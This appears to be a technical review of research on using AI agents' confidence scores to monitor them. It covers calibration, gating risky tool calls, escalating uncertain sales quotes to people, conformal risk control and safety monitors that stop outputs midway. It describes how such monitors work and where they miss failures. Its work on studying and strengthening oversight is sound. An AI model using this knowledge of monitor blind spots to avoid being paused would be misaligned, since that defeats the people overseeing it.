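Combining estimates in a way that improves ranking can worsen calibration. Kaddour and colleagues combined GPT's estimates from before and after the work. Taking the higher of the two gave GPT's best ranking (AUROC 0.68) and its worst calibration (ECE 0.44). Taking the lower gave an AUROC of 0.57 and an ECE of 0.32. If these differences hold up in a larger sample, a monitor should use the higher estimate and set its threshold from past outcomes.

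### Scores from the whole run

Better ranking requires new information, which might come from the rest of the run. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) collected the log-probabilities of the tokens in every step and reduced them to 48 features. These include how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, how high it is in the first and last steps, and how long the run is. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to graded runs to learn which features go with failure. They call the method Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC).

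They tested it on eight sets of questions and tasks. The table compares the agent's stated confidence with the version of HTC that selects the most useful features:

| Test | ECE, stated | ECE, HTC | AUROC, stated | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

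HTC improved both calibration and ranking on all three benchmarks, but ranking improved least where calibration improved most. On HLE, the score was almost perfectly calibrated but still ranked runs poorly.

Calibration also transferred less well than ranking. Training HTC on MMLU-Pro instead of HLE left its AUROC on HLE at 0.645 but raised its ECE from 0.031 to 0.504. A developer who gives an agent a new kind of work should recheck the threshold, even if the score still ranks runs well.

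Zhang, Xiong and Wu emphasise the calibration of a general version, which they trained on seven of the tests and applied to the eighth, GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. The general version had an ECE of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a version trained on GAIA. But the version trained on GAIA ranked runs better, with an AUROC of 0.686 against 0.647.

HTC needs several hundred graded runs and log-probabilities from every step, which many vendors no longer return. None of the eight tests involves fixing software. The experiments also scored finished runs, so they show whether a monitor could hold back a result but not whether it could stop a harmful step in time.

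### Vetoing steps that are likely to fail

Grotov and Malykh tested HTC on coding agents, using it to predict whether the next step's code would run. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software problems, it had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.57 for the agent's stated confidence. For closed models, they ran the agent's text through a small open-weight model and used that model's log-probabilities instead. After training on past runs, this method reached 0.77. These scores are much better than those in Kaddour's study, but the prediction task was easier, since code can run without an error and still not fix the bug.

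The method then served as a gate in front of the agent's tools. If the predicted chance of success was too low, the gate blocked the code and prompted the agent to plan again. The share of calls that ended in an error fell from 21% to 15%, and the agent used 14% fewer tokens. But it solved fewer tasks, 44% instead of 49%. On a second benchmark, DA-Code, errors fell from 14% to 6% and the share of solved tasks barely changed (64% to 63%).

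On SWE-bench Verified, the gate blocked 72% of the calls that would have failed and 14% of those that would have run. At an error rate of 21%, about 11 of every 26 blocked calls would have run.

An agent can't see from a low confidence score what was wrong, as it could from a refusal by the airline gates. Letting the code fail may be more useful, because a coding agent can usually recover from an error in a test environment, and the error message often shows what to fix. Confidence gates make more sense for steps that are expensive or hard to undo.

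### Uncertainty about the action or the request

A single confidence score doesn't show whether the agent is unsure about its action or about what the user wants. An agent told to "delete inactive customers" might be sure that its filter works but unsure what "inactive" means, in which case it should ask the user. If it were unsure about the filter, it might instead test the filter on a few records.

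Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents numerically rate their confidence in the next action and the incompleteness of the request at every step. The incompleteness rating ran from 0 for a fully specified request to 1 for one missing critical details. If an agent rated incompleteness at 0.5 or above, it had to ask for clarification.

Matsnev tested this on simulated online shopping (WebShop) and household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), after removing details such as a product's colour from half of the requests. He scored the agents by F1, which combines the share of unclear requests they asked about with the share of their questions that were necessary. Averaged over five models, F1 was 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks, compared with 0.39 and 0.18 for agents that stated only one confidence. The results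 varied widely. GPT-5.1, for example, asked about unclear requests 48% of the time on the household tasks but only about 10% of the time on the shopping tasks.

GPT-5.1's confidence in the action was badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.24 and 0.66. Yet the last confidence it stated in a run had an AUROC of 0.90 on ordinary shopping tasks and 0.94 on household tasks. Matsnev concludes that such scores are useful for ranking, but not as probabilities unless they are recalibrated.

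Kaddour's results show that good ranking can't be assumed on coding tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that failure is easier to recognise in Matsnev's tests. An agent can easily tell that it never found a mug, but a broken patch may look finished. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) left WebShop and ALFWorld out of its main comparison because self-reported confidence already does so well there. On Matsnev's third test, however, which uses simulated websites, GPT-5.1's AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.73 depending on the prompt.

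Run length can also make confidence look more informative than it is. Failed household runs were longer than successful ones. When Matsnev combined the confidence from all steps into a geometric mean, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.96. Replacing the stated confidences with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94, and a score based only on the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. A developer should compare any confidence score with run length before relying on it. A monitor also can't use the final length to pause a run early, because that length is available only after the run ends.

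Asking for more numbers may distract the agent from its task. On the simulated websites, GPT-5.1 completed 32.1% of tasks when it stated one confidence number and 19.2% when it stated both. Across all models and tests, the average completion rate fell only from 28.6% to 27.0%, which could be due to chance.

### Graded past runs and newer models

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried to improve an agent's confidence estimates by using its own record. Their method stores each past task with the agent's stated confidence and the graded outcome. For a new task, it finds the 50 past cases most similar in content and stated confidence, and calculates the fraction that succeeded. It also shows the model these cases and asks for a new estimate, then averages that estimate with the fraction.

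Platt scaling gives every run with a stated confidence of 90% the same new score. This method can give two such runs different scores if the agent has often failed at tasks like one of them, so it can improve the ranking of runs. It also works without log-probabilities. Averaged over four models, it had the best AUROC and the lowest ECE on all nine datasets in the main comparison, including SWE-bench Verified, against alternatives that included Platt scaling with the same graded outcomes.

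Withholding the 10% of runs with the lowest scores raised the success rate among the rest by up to 8.7 points on agent tasks. The gain on software problems must have been smaller, because the models solved 31% to 59% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Even if every withheld run was a failure, the best model's success rate could rise only from 59% to about 66%. A third of its accepted patches would still be broken, so a monitor would need to pause far more than 10% of runs.

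The newest models in these studies are Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both in the work on past runs. None covers Claude Opus 5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which may judge their own work better or worse. A developer who wants to rely on a newer model's confidence should first grade several hundred of its runs, because with 100 tasks per model, Kaddour's AUROCs were uncertain by about ±0.12.

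## Web-research agents: when confidence becomes informative

A web-research agent answers a question by searching the web and reading pages, often for dozens of steps. If its stated confidence predicted failure early in a run, a monitor could pause the run and save the remaining steps. To test this, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' confidence at every step in *Last Step Matters*. Confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones well at the end of a run, but poorly before then.

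### Confidence over the course of a run

Li and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 200 questions from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online; 289 from its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh; and 157 text-only questions from HLE. Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per run. The average run took 32 steps on BrowseComp and 14 on HLE.

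The agent gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with every tool call. The researchers also computed four scores from its token probabilities, including perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the agent's text was under those probabilities. For runs of at least 11 steps, they calculated how well each score, taken at different points in the run, predicted a correct final answer.

Averaged over the 15 combinations of model and question set, no score had an AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point. At 90% of the run, all of them were still below 0.70. At the end, verbal confidence reached 0.85. The jump appeared in every model:

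| Model | AUROC at 20% | At 50% | At 70% | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.564 | 0.561 | 0.567 | 0.876 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.647 | 0.820 |

Kimi K2.6, the largest of the five models, answered the most questions correctly. Its confidence signal was the best of the five early on but the weakest at the end. Among the other four models, there is no clear relationship between size and early AUROC.

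Combining information from several steps barely helped. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the mean AUROC at the halfway point from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers trained on verbal confidence and the token scores together did no better than verbal confidence alone.

The wording of the prompt could explain part of the weak early signal. Li and colleagues asked how likely the current step was to find relevant information, but compared the answer with the outcome of the whole run. A search can be useful in a run that eventually fails. They also tried two prompts about reaching the correct final answer, and confidence was again a weak signal early in the run and a much better one at the end. They tested these prompts on only one model and two of the question sets.

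### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, where the agent abandons one line of search for another. In their BrowseComp example, the agent has to name a headmaster from the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. The answer is Francis L. Bartels.

| Step | What the agent did | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
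| 1 | Searched for a headmaster who became an ambassador in the 1970s | 70% |
| 2 | Reworded the same search | 65% |
| 3 | Switched to headmasters whose student won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switched to a search that combined all three clues | 55% |
| 5 | Opened the Wikipedia page on Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Searched for Nobel winners from his school | 90% |
| 7 | Confirmed the answer | 95% |

The agent soon abandoned the searches it made at steps 1 and 2, so its confidence at those steps revealed little about the final answer. Its confidence was lowest at step 4, in the search that led to Bartels. A monitor that paused the run when confidence fell below 60% would have paused it there.

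The researchers counted switches by searching the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, 70% on BrowseComp-zh and 37% on HLE. The true rates are probably higher, because the search missed about a quarter of the switches in 200 runs labelled by hand.

Confidence became more informative after the last switch. The correlation between confidence and a correct answer stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the switch and was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

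Question difficulty alone doesn't explain this pattern. Hard questions might both cause more switches and make confidence less reliable, so Li and colleagues grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs by how often the model had answered each question correctly. From the step before the last switch to five steps after it, AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

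But steps after the last switch also come later in the run, when the agent has read more pages, so the analysis can't separate the effect of settling on a path from the effect of having more evidence. A live monitor also couldn't use the last switch as a signal, because it can be identified only after the run ends.

Command-line tasks give the explanation some support. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 such tasks, only half of the runs contained a switch, and three of the models had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point. Li and colleagues suggest that early steps constrain later ones more than they do in web research, because commands change files. Commands also return error messages, which could help an agent judge its progress whether or not it switches. The result doesn't extend to all coding work, since Kaddour and colleagues found almost no difference in mid-run confidence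 between successful and failed patches.

### Hard questions and bad attempts

An agent with an AUROC of 0.85 might just be stating lower confidence on hard questions, without being able to tell its good attempts at a question from its bad ones.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks. An agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's success rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.50, because all ten attempts get the same score.

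The same problem could affect Li's results. With eight runs on each of 200 questions, at most 0.5% of the pairs used to compute a BrowseComp AUROC compare two runs on the same question. Grouping by difficulty reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because each group still contains many questions.

A score that identifies hard questions is useful if the monitor holds back doubtful answers for a person to check. If the monitor instead stops a run so that the agent can try again, the agent faces the same question, so the score has to show whether that particular attempt was going badly. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early monitors had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. In their simulations with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early helped only at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

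Watching what the agent does may give a better early warning than asking how confident it is. Li and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.1, look for patterns such as repeated failed searches in GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs. Halfway through the runs, this method had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence. At the end, stated confidence was better, at 0.93 against 0.81. The experiment covered one pair of models and one set of questions, and its AUROCs also compare runs on different questions.

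### Why stated confidence beat the token scores

At the end of a run, verbal confidence predicted success better than the token scores in all 15 combinations, when each score was summarised across steps using the method that worked best overall. Studies of question answering have often found the opposite. For example, HTC, which uses token probabilities, beat stated confidence on three sets of questions, including HLE. No experiment has established why the results differ, but there are several plausible reasons.

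The token scores measured different things. Perplexity over a whole step reflects how predictable the wording was, which may have little to do with whether the answer is right. Zhao and colleagues got better results by having a model judge whether an action was correct and using the probability of its verdict. Li and colleagues didn't test such a score. HTC also had the advantage of having learned from graded runs which token features correlate with failure.

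The agent also has more evidence by the last step, so its stated confidence can reflect whether the pages it read confirm every clue in the question. But once it has settled on a name, the tokens of that name may be highly probable whether or not the evidence supports that answer.

The type of question may matter too. An agent that has found the right headmaster can check his dates and career, but an answer to an expert question in HLE can be hard to check even after several searches. Verbal confidence had a lower final AUROC on HLE than on BrowseComp for all five models. On HLE, agreement among the eight runs predicted success better than verbal confidence did for the two models on which the researchers tested it, but a monitor would need eight complete runs to use it.

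Some models may also be worse at stating their confidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, on household tasks, text games and online shopping. Its token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence in all three. Hathidara then trained it to state a confidence that matched the outcomes of recorded runs, and stated confidence became the better predictor. On the shopping tasks, its AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.430 for token probabilities.

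### Restarting after a low-confidence finish

A monitor can use the final confidence to decide whether to accept an answer or have the agent start again. Li and colleagues report how well two thresholds would identify failed runs, from which one can work out what would happen to 100 typical runs, 62 of which fail:

| When the monitor checks | Threshold | Failed runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
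|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 38 of 62 | 18 of 38 |
| Halfway | 90% | 60 of 62 | 33 of 38 |
| At the end | 80% | 29 of 62 | 2 of 38 |
| At the end | 90% | 47 of 62 | 6 of 38 |

These counts are approximate because they come from averages over all 15 combinations. Halfway through a run, the monitor would stop nearly half of the successful runs at the lower threshold and most of them at the higher one. At the end, a threshold of 90% would stop three quarters of the failures and about a sixth of the successes. The agents were still overconfident at that point, with a mean confidence of 65% and an ECE of 0.34.

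Li and colleagues then compared restarting the agent with intervening midway through a run. To test restarts, they let the agent finish its run and state its confidence. If its confidence was below 90%, it started again with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong, for up to ten runs in total. To intervene midway, they used the method from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). When the agent's confidence falls below a threshold, here 80%, this method shows it the concerns it has stated and asks for a new response.

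Restarting gave higher accuracy with a similar number of steps, for both models tested and on all three question sets. Accuracy rose with each additional restart.

The comparison doesn't show that timing caused the difference. A restarted agent had a clean history and knew which answer to avoid, while an agent that reflected midway kept its earlier history and could end the reflection by reporting higher confidence. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) also found that interruptions themselves can harm the performance of agents that usually succeed. Li and colleagues didn't compare their method with restarting runs at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using confidence to choose which runs to restart.

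Restarting suits web research because searching and reading leave almost nothing to undo, whereas an agent that has emailed a customer can't unsend the email by restarting.

### Why step confidences cannot simply be multiplied

A monitor could try to estimate a run's chance of success while it is underway by multiplying together the agent's confidence in each step. If 20 steps are independent and each has a 0.95 probability of success, the chance that all succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

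The steps of a real run depend on each other. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the chance that both succeed as:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If one fair coin decides both steps, each succeeds half the time, so the product of their success rates is 0.25. The second term corrects this to 0.5 if both steps need heads (ρ = 1), or to 0 if they need opposite sides (ρ = −1).

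Lin and colleagues measured this effect in Qwen3.5-9B's ALFWorld runs. They counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the actual success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but all 20 steps were correct in 62% of runs. The product was too low because correct steps tended to occur in the same runs.

Overconfidence makes the product too high, because a small excess at each step grows with every multiplication. Lin and colleagues also had a model answer chains of four maths or trivia questions. The ECE of its confidence in single answers was 0.16 to 0.20. When they multiplied the four confidences to predict whether the whole chain was correct, the ECE rose to between 0.36 and 0.53.

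The product is also a poor guide when an agent switches paths, because it estimates the chance that every step succeeds, and a research agent can fail at several searches and still find the answer. Multiplying the seven confidences in the headmaster run gives 11%, even though the agent found the right man and ended with 95% confidence.

### A baseline that only counts steps

Lin and colleagues also asked agents at every step for the probability that the whole task would succeed. They compared this forecast with a baseline that knew only the step number and had learned from other runs how often a run succeeds after reaching, say, step 20. Stated confidence didn't consistently beat the baseline:

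| Model and task | AUROC, stated forecast | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.768 |

HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document, and the runs averaged only about three steps. The small advantage of stated confidence on these questions could be due to chance. On the same questions, forecasts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model, ranked runs clearly better than the step number, which was no better than guessing. But Gemini's forecasts were too high at every step, by an average of about 25 points early in the run.

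On ALFWorld, the step number worked well because successful runs tended to finish early, while failing ones continued towards the limit of 50 steps. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means its forecasts were usually higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. A monitor that paused on low confidence would have stopped the wrong runs more often than one that chose at random.

These AUROCs cover forecasts from every step, so they are compatible with Matsnev's result of 0.94 for GPT-5.1's last stated confidence on household tasks. A monitor that acts during the run must rely on the earlier forecasts.

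Training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hathidara's training raised the AUROC of stated confidence from near 0.5 to 0.681 on household tasks, 0.722 on text games and 0.850 on shopping. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better on household tasks (0.787) and text games (0.855), but worse on shopping (0.799).

### Before an irreversible step

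A monitor can wait for a research agent's final answer and waste only time and compute. But if an agent is about to delete customer records halfway through a task, the monitor has to decide whether to pause the agent before the call runs. That decision depends on whether the call is correct, rather than whether the task will succeed.

Suppose an agent has to delete inactive customers and then write a report on the remaining ones. If its filter is right but the data for the report is missing, an accurate forecast of its chance of completing the whole task will be low, so the monitor pauses a correct deletion. If the filter is wrong, the agent may not notice and can forecast success because the report looks easy.

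Li and colleagues, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, and Hathidara all compared their scores with the outcome of the whole run. The scores predicted that outcome poorly early in a run, which is a good reason not to pause a run on an early forecast, but this doesn't show how well an agent can judge its next action. Grotov and Malykh did predict something about the next step, but only whether its code would run without an error (AUROC 0.82).

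Lin and colleagues' direct evidence from ALFWorld, a simulated household, is discouraging. At the first wrong step of a run, average confidence in the action was 86% for Qwen3.5-9B and 84% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's figure seems close to its usual confidence, since about 96% of its steps were correct and its stated confidence was 11 to 13 points below that rate. A confidence threshold would therefore have had little chance of singling out the mistake. At most one in ten runs with a wrong step succeeded. Both models are small, and wrong steps in ALFWorld are usually reversible, so the figures may not apply to a stronger agent deleting real records.

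A developer who wants to use confidence at such a point should ask the agent how confident it is in the specific call immediately before it runs, and grade the answers by whether past calls were correct. Where possible, the agent should also finish its research before proposing the irreversible call. Li's results suggest that confidence is most informative once the agent has gathered its evidence and settled on an answer, although those results cover only answers, not actions.

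## A sales-quoting assistant that hands uncertain cases to a person

A confidence threshold is most likely to work when an agent chooses between a few fixed options, the right answer soon becomes known, and new cases resemble the past ones used to set the threshold. Business quoting nearly meets these conditions. When a customer asks for a bigger discount or the cost of the goods changes, a salesperson has to decide whether to accept the new terms. In *LoMASA*, Liu and Du (2026) built an assistant that makes these decisions with two open-weight models on one desktop computer and hands uncertain cases to a person.

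### The decisions and the pricing rules

After each change to a quote, the assistant decides whether to commit to the terms, commit with conditions or hold, and whether to escalate the quote to a manager. Ordinary code does the arithmetic. Suppose a product has a list price of $100 and costs the company $80, and the customer wants a 5% discount and 60 days to pay. The price falls to $95, financing the 60 days at 6% a year costs about $0.94, and the margin is (95 − 80 − 0.94)/95, or 14.8%.

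The company's target margin is 15%, its minimum is 5%, and a salesperson may discount by at most 8%. Code sends every quote that breaks the minimum margin or the discount limit to a manager, whatever the models output. The other decisions are uncertain because Liu and Du grade them by the next day's cost. If the cost stays at $80, the right answer is to commit with conditions. If it falls to $79, the margin becomes 15.9%, and the right answer is to commit, provided the company can deliver the quantity.

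Liu and Du simulated the quotes from public sales and supply-chain data. They used 1,000 quotes as a library of past cases, 300 to set the thresholds and 500 for the test. Each quote changed two to four times, which gave 1,512 test decisions.

### Confidence from the answer options

The faster model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads the quote, the policy and eight similar past cases with their outcomes. It then gets a multiple-choice question in which each option is a single token, so one pass through the model gives a log-probability zᵢ for every option. Software turns these into probabilities that add up to 1:

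pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The highest probability is the model's confidence. T is a "temperature" that Liu and Du fitted to past outcomes. With T = 2, probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% would become 59%, 26% and 15%, which would help if the model were overconfident. The model was already well calibrated on whether to commit, with an ECE of 0.016 before the correction and 0.018 after. On escalation, the correction halved the ECE from 0.032 to 0.016.

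The same model's stated confidence was much less accurate, with an ECE of 0.125 on the commit question. It also ranked decisions worse. Liu and Du measured this by the average error rate among accepted decisions as the threshold moves from strict to loose, which was 0.152 for stated confidence and 0.092 for the option probabilities. Part of that gap arose because the model made more mistakes when it had to state a confidence (26% against 21%). The two methods were closer at identifying which quotes needed escalating beyond those the rules caught, with AUROCs of 0.728 for stated confidence and 0.782 for the option probabilities.

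The past cases did much of the work on escalation. Without them, the AUROC of the option probabilities fell from 0.782 to 0.631.

### From the fast model to the salesperson

For each question, Liu and Du chose the lowest confidence threshold that kept errors to at most 10% of accepted decisions on the 300 validation quotes. For the fast model, the thresholds were 0.739 for committing and 0.619 for escalating. If its confidence on either question is below the threshold, a slower model, Qwen3.8-27B, reasons about the quote in text and answers again. The system uses that answer if the slower model's confidence is at least 0.997, and otherwise the salesperson decides.

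A model that is right 90% of the time only when its confidence reaches 99.7% is badly overconfident. The slow model settled only 1.5% of the commit decisions, and in a subset of 30 quotes it agreed with all 53 of the fast model's confident decisions. It took a median of 47 seconds per decision, compared with under three for the full system. Liu and Du conclude that a company could skip this stage and use the slow model only to write replies.

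| Who decided | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A manager, because of a pricing rule | 643 | 42.5% |
| The models | 574 | 38.0% |
| The salesperson | 295 | 19.5% |

The models' 574 decisions include 53 escalations to a manager, so only 521 decisions, or 34%, needed no person at all.

On the commit question, 10.6% of the models' 574 answers were wrong, slightly above the 10% target. A baseline that applied the pricing rules at today's cost had the same accuracy on these cases. But the models reduced risk, since 15 of their commitments later fell below the minimum margin, compared with 26 for the baseline. They did this through the 53 escalations, 42 of which were unnecessary.

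Across the whole test, 49 quotes passed the rules but fell below the 5% minimum margin the next day. LoMASA escalated 11 of them, handed 23 to the salesperson and missed 15. A better rule might also have caught many of them, because quotes that fall below the minimum overnight usually start close to it. For example, the company could send every quote with a margin under 7% to a manager. Liu and Du didn't test this, so it's unclear how much the confidence score would add to a rule with a well-chosen threshold. They also didn't measure how long people spend on the cases they receive.

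### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

LoMASA's thresholds met the 10% target on the validation quotes but were not guaranteed to meet it on new ones. Choosing the lowest threshold that passes also makes it more likely that the chosen threshold passed by luck. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found that thresholds set without a formal guarantee missed their targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings.

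Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a method that allows for this. Chow's rule derives a threshold from costs and needs calibrated probabilities, whereas conformal risk control starts from a target error rate and works with any score. The developer takes n past cases with known outcomes and counts a loss of 1 for each wrong case that a threshold would have let through. They then choose the loosest threshold for which

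(errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target

With 199 past cases and a target of 5%, nine errors are allowed, because (9 + 1)/200 is exactly 5%. A hypothetical set of results shows the choice:

| Threshold | Cases let through | Errors let through | (errors + 1)/200 | Errors as a share of cases let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 2 | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 0.90 | 95 | 5 | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| 0.80 | 130 | 9 | 5.0% | 6.9% |
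| 0.75 | 145 | 12 | 6.5% | 8.3% |

The developer would choose 0.80. The extra 1 in the formula counts the next case as an error. Suppose someone added the new case to the 199 old ones and chose the loosest threshold that let through at most ten errors among all 200. If the new case is equally likely to be any of the 200, the chance that it is one of those errors is at most 10/200, or 5%. The developer's actual threshold is at least as strict, because it already allows for the new case being an error.

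The 5% is a share of all cases, including those the monitor pauses. Among the cases let through at 0.80, 6.9% were wrong. LoMASA's target applied only to accepted decisions, so it measures something different from the 5%.

In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to an agent that operates a phone, using a separately trained model to score the risk of each tap before it happens. They write that a 1% budget keeps harmful actions to 1% of those the agent carries out by itself, but their formula divides by all proposed actions. If the model let half of the proposed actions through, up to 2% of the actions carried out could be harmful. Such a budget can also be easy to meet, because most taps are harmless. Even on tasks designed to provoke harm, an unguarded phone agent had a harm rate of 3.6%, which is within the 5% budget that Feng and colleagues use in some of their tests.

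The guarantee applies to the average over cases, not to any particular case. A quoting assistant could make errors on 2% of small orders and 20% of large ones and still meet a 5% target. The guarantee is also an average over the sets of past cases a developer might have collected, so with 199 cases, the true error rate at the chosen threshold could easily be 3.5% or 6.5%. A developer who wants 90% confidence that the true rate is at most 5% can allow only five errors instead of nine, by an exact binomial calculation.

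Strict error targets need a lot of data. Even with no errors in the past cases, a 5% target needs at least 19 cases, and a target of one error in 5,000 needs at least 4,999.

They can also require many pauses. Kotte calculates that if a model is wrong in a fraction μ of all cases and the target error rate among accepted cases is α, any method must hand over at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all cases. GPT-5.2-Codex failed 65% of its tasks in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. To bring the error rate among accepted patches down to 10%, the monitor would have to pause at least (0.65 − 0.10)/0.90, or 61%, of all patches, even with a score that ranked them perfectly. With a score that ranked them poorly, it would have to pause many more.

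### Robots that ask for help

Using such guarantees to decide when a language model should ask for help goes back to KnowNo, a system for robots. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The model proposes four actions, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is above a cutoff. The robot acts if one option remains and asks a person to choose if several do.

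KnowNo sets the cutoff with conformal prediction, the older method that Angelopoulos and colleagues generalised. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot ended up with a correct plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, 62% of its plans were correct.

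When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, 87% of plans were still correct but the request rate rose to 86%. The guarantee therefore holds even when the score is poor, but the person has to answer more questions. The guarantee also depends on the person always answering correctly.

### CRC Monitor

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control to stop a model partway through its output. A second model, the verifier, scores the output after every step, and the CRC Monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. In the main tests, the target limits the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good outputs that the monitor stops.

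They tested it on maths problems, of which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The false alarm rate stayed within the target on average, and the monitor caught wrong solutions after about half of the steps. Its score came from a separate model trained to check each step of a solution, not from stated confidence, which was a weak signal at that stage in web-research agents.

*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of this work, reports detection rates for a false alarm target of 20%. CRC Monitor caught about 80% of Mistral's wrong solutions and 75% of Claude's. In conversations where people tried to get harmful answers, it caught only 32% of the harmful ones, while a more complex monitor that uses the whole history of scores caught 54%.

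A 20% false alarm rate is much worse for a model that is usually right. Out of 100 solutions by Claude, the monitor could wrongly stop 18 of the 90 correct ones and would catch seven or eight of the ten wrong ones. About 70% of its alarms would be false, compared with about 8% for Mistral by the same calculation.

To prevent harm, a developer would usually want to limit missed failures instead. Schirmer and colleagues do this in an appendix by applying the formula only to past failures. That takes much more data, since collecting 199 failures from an agent that fails one run in ten requires about 2,000 graded runs. A strict limit on missed failures also produced many false alarms, especially for Claude.

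Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the verifier with Mistral's own log-probabilities, scoring each step by its least likely token. At a false alarm target of about 30%, this caught around half of the wrong solutions, while the verifier caught over 90% and random scores would have caught 30%.

### When past cases stop resembling new ones

Conformal risk control assumes that past and new cases are exchangeable, which means that if someone shuffled the new case in among the old ones, its position would give no information about whether it was an error.

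This assumption fails when the product list changes. Suppose a company sets a threshold that lets through errors on 5% of quotes for its old products, then adds a product whose cost is much less stable. The new product soon makes up a tenth of all quotes. If the assistant lets through errors on 25% of the new product's quotes, the overall error rate rises to 7%. If it lets through errors on all of them, the rate rises to 14.5%. A new model version can also break the assumption, because 90% confidence from the new model may not correspond to the same error rate as before.

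Kotte tested this by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another, such as a different collection of trivia questions. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 tests. The tests were hard, because the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new data. Adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't help either. A monitor that withheld every answer it couldn't certify met the target in all 16 tests, but it had to be given the correct answers afterward, even for the cases it withheld. A quoting assistant could get those answers, because the next day's cost shows the right decision for every quote.

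If the mix of cases changes but similar cases still have the same chance of error, the developer can give more weight to past cases of the types that have become common. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee. Feng and colleagues suggest weighting by how often people use each phone app. Weighting can't help with a product that has no past cases, so a person should review its quotes until enough outcomes are available.

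The assumption also fails because an agent's steps depend on its earlier ones. Tool calls from the same run tend to succeed or fail together, so 199 calls from 20 runs contain much less information than 199 separate cases. LoMASA has this problem too, because all decisions about one quote share the same next-day cost, and a jump in that cost could make several of them wrong at once.

The agent's actions also change what it sees next. If it deletes the wrong customers, every later query runs on a damaged database, a situation that may never have occurred in past cases. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case and score it by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step. Feng and colleagues keep segments of a run together when they split their data, which reduces the dependence but doesn't remove it.

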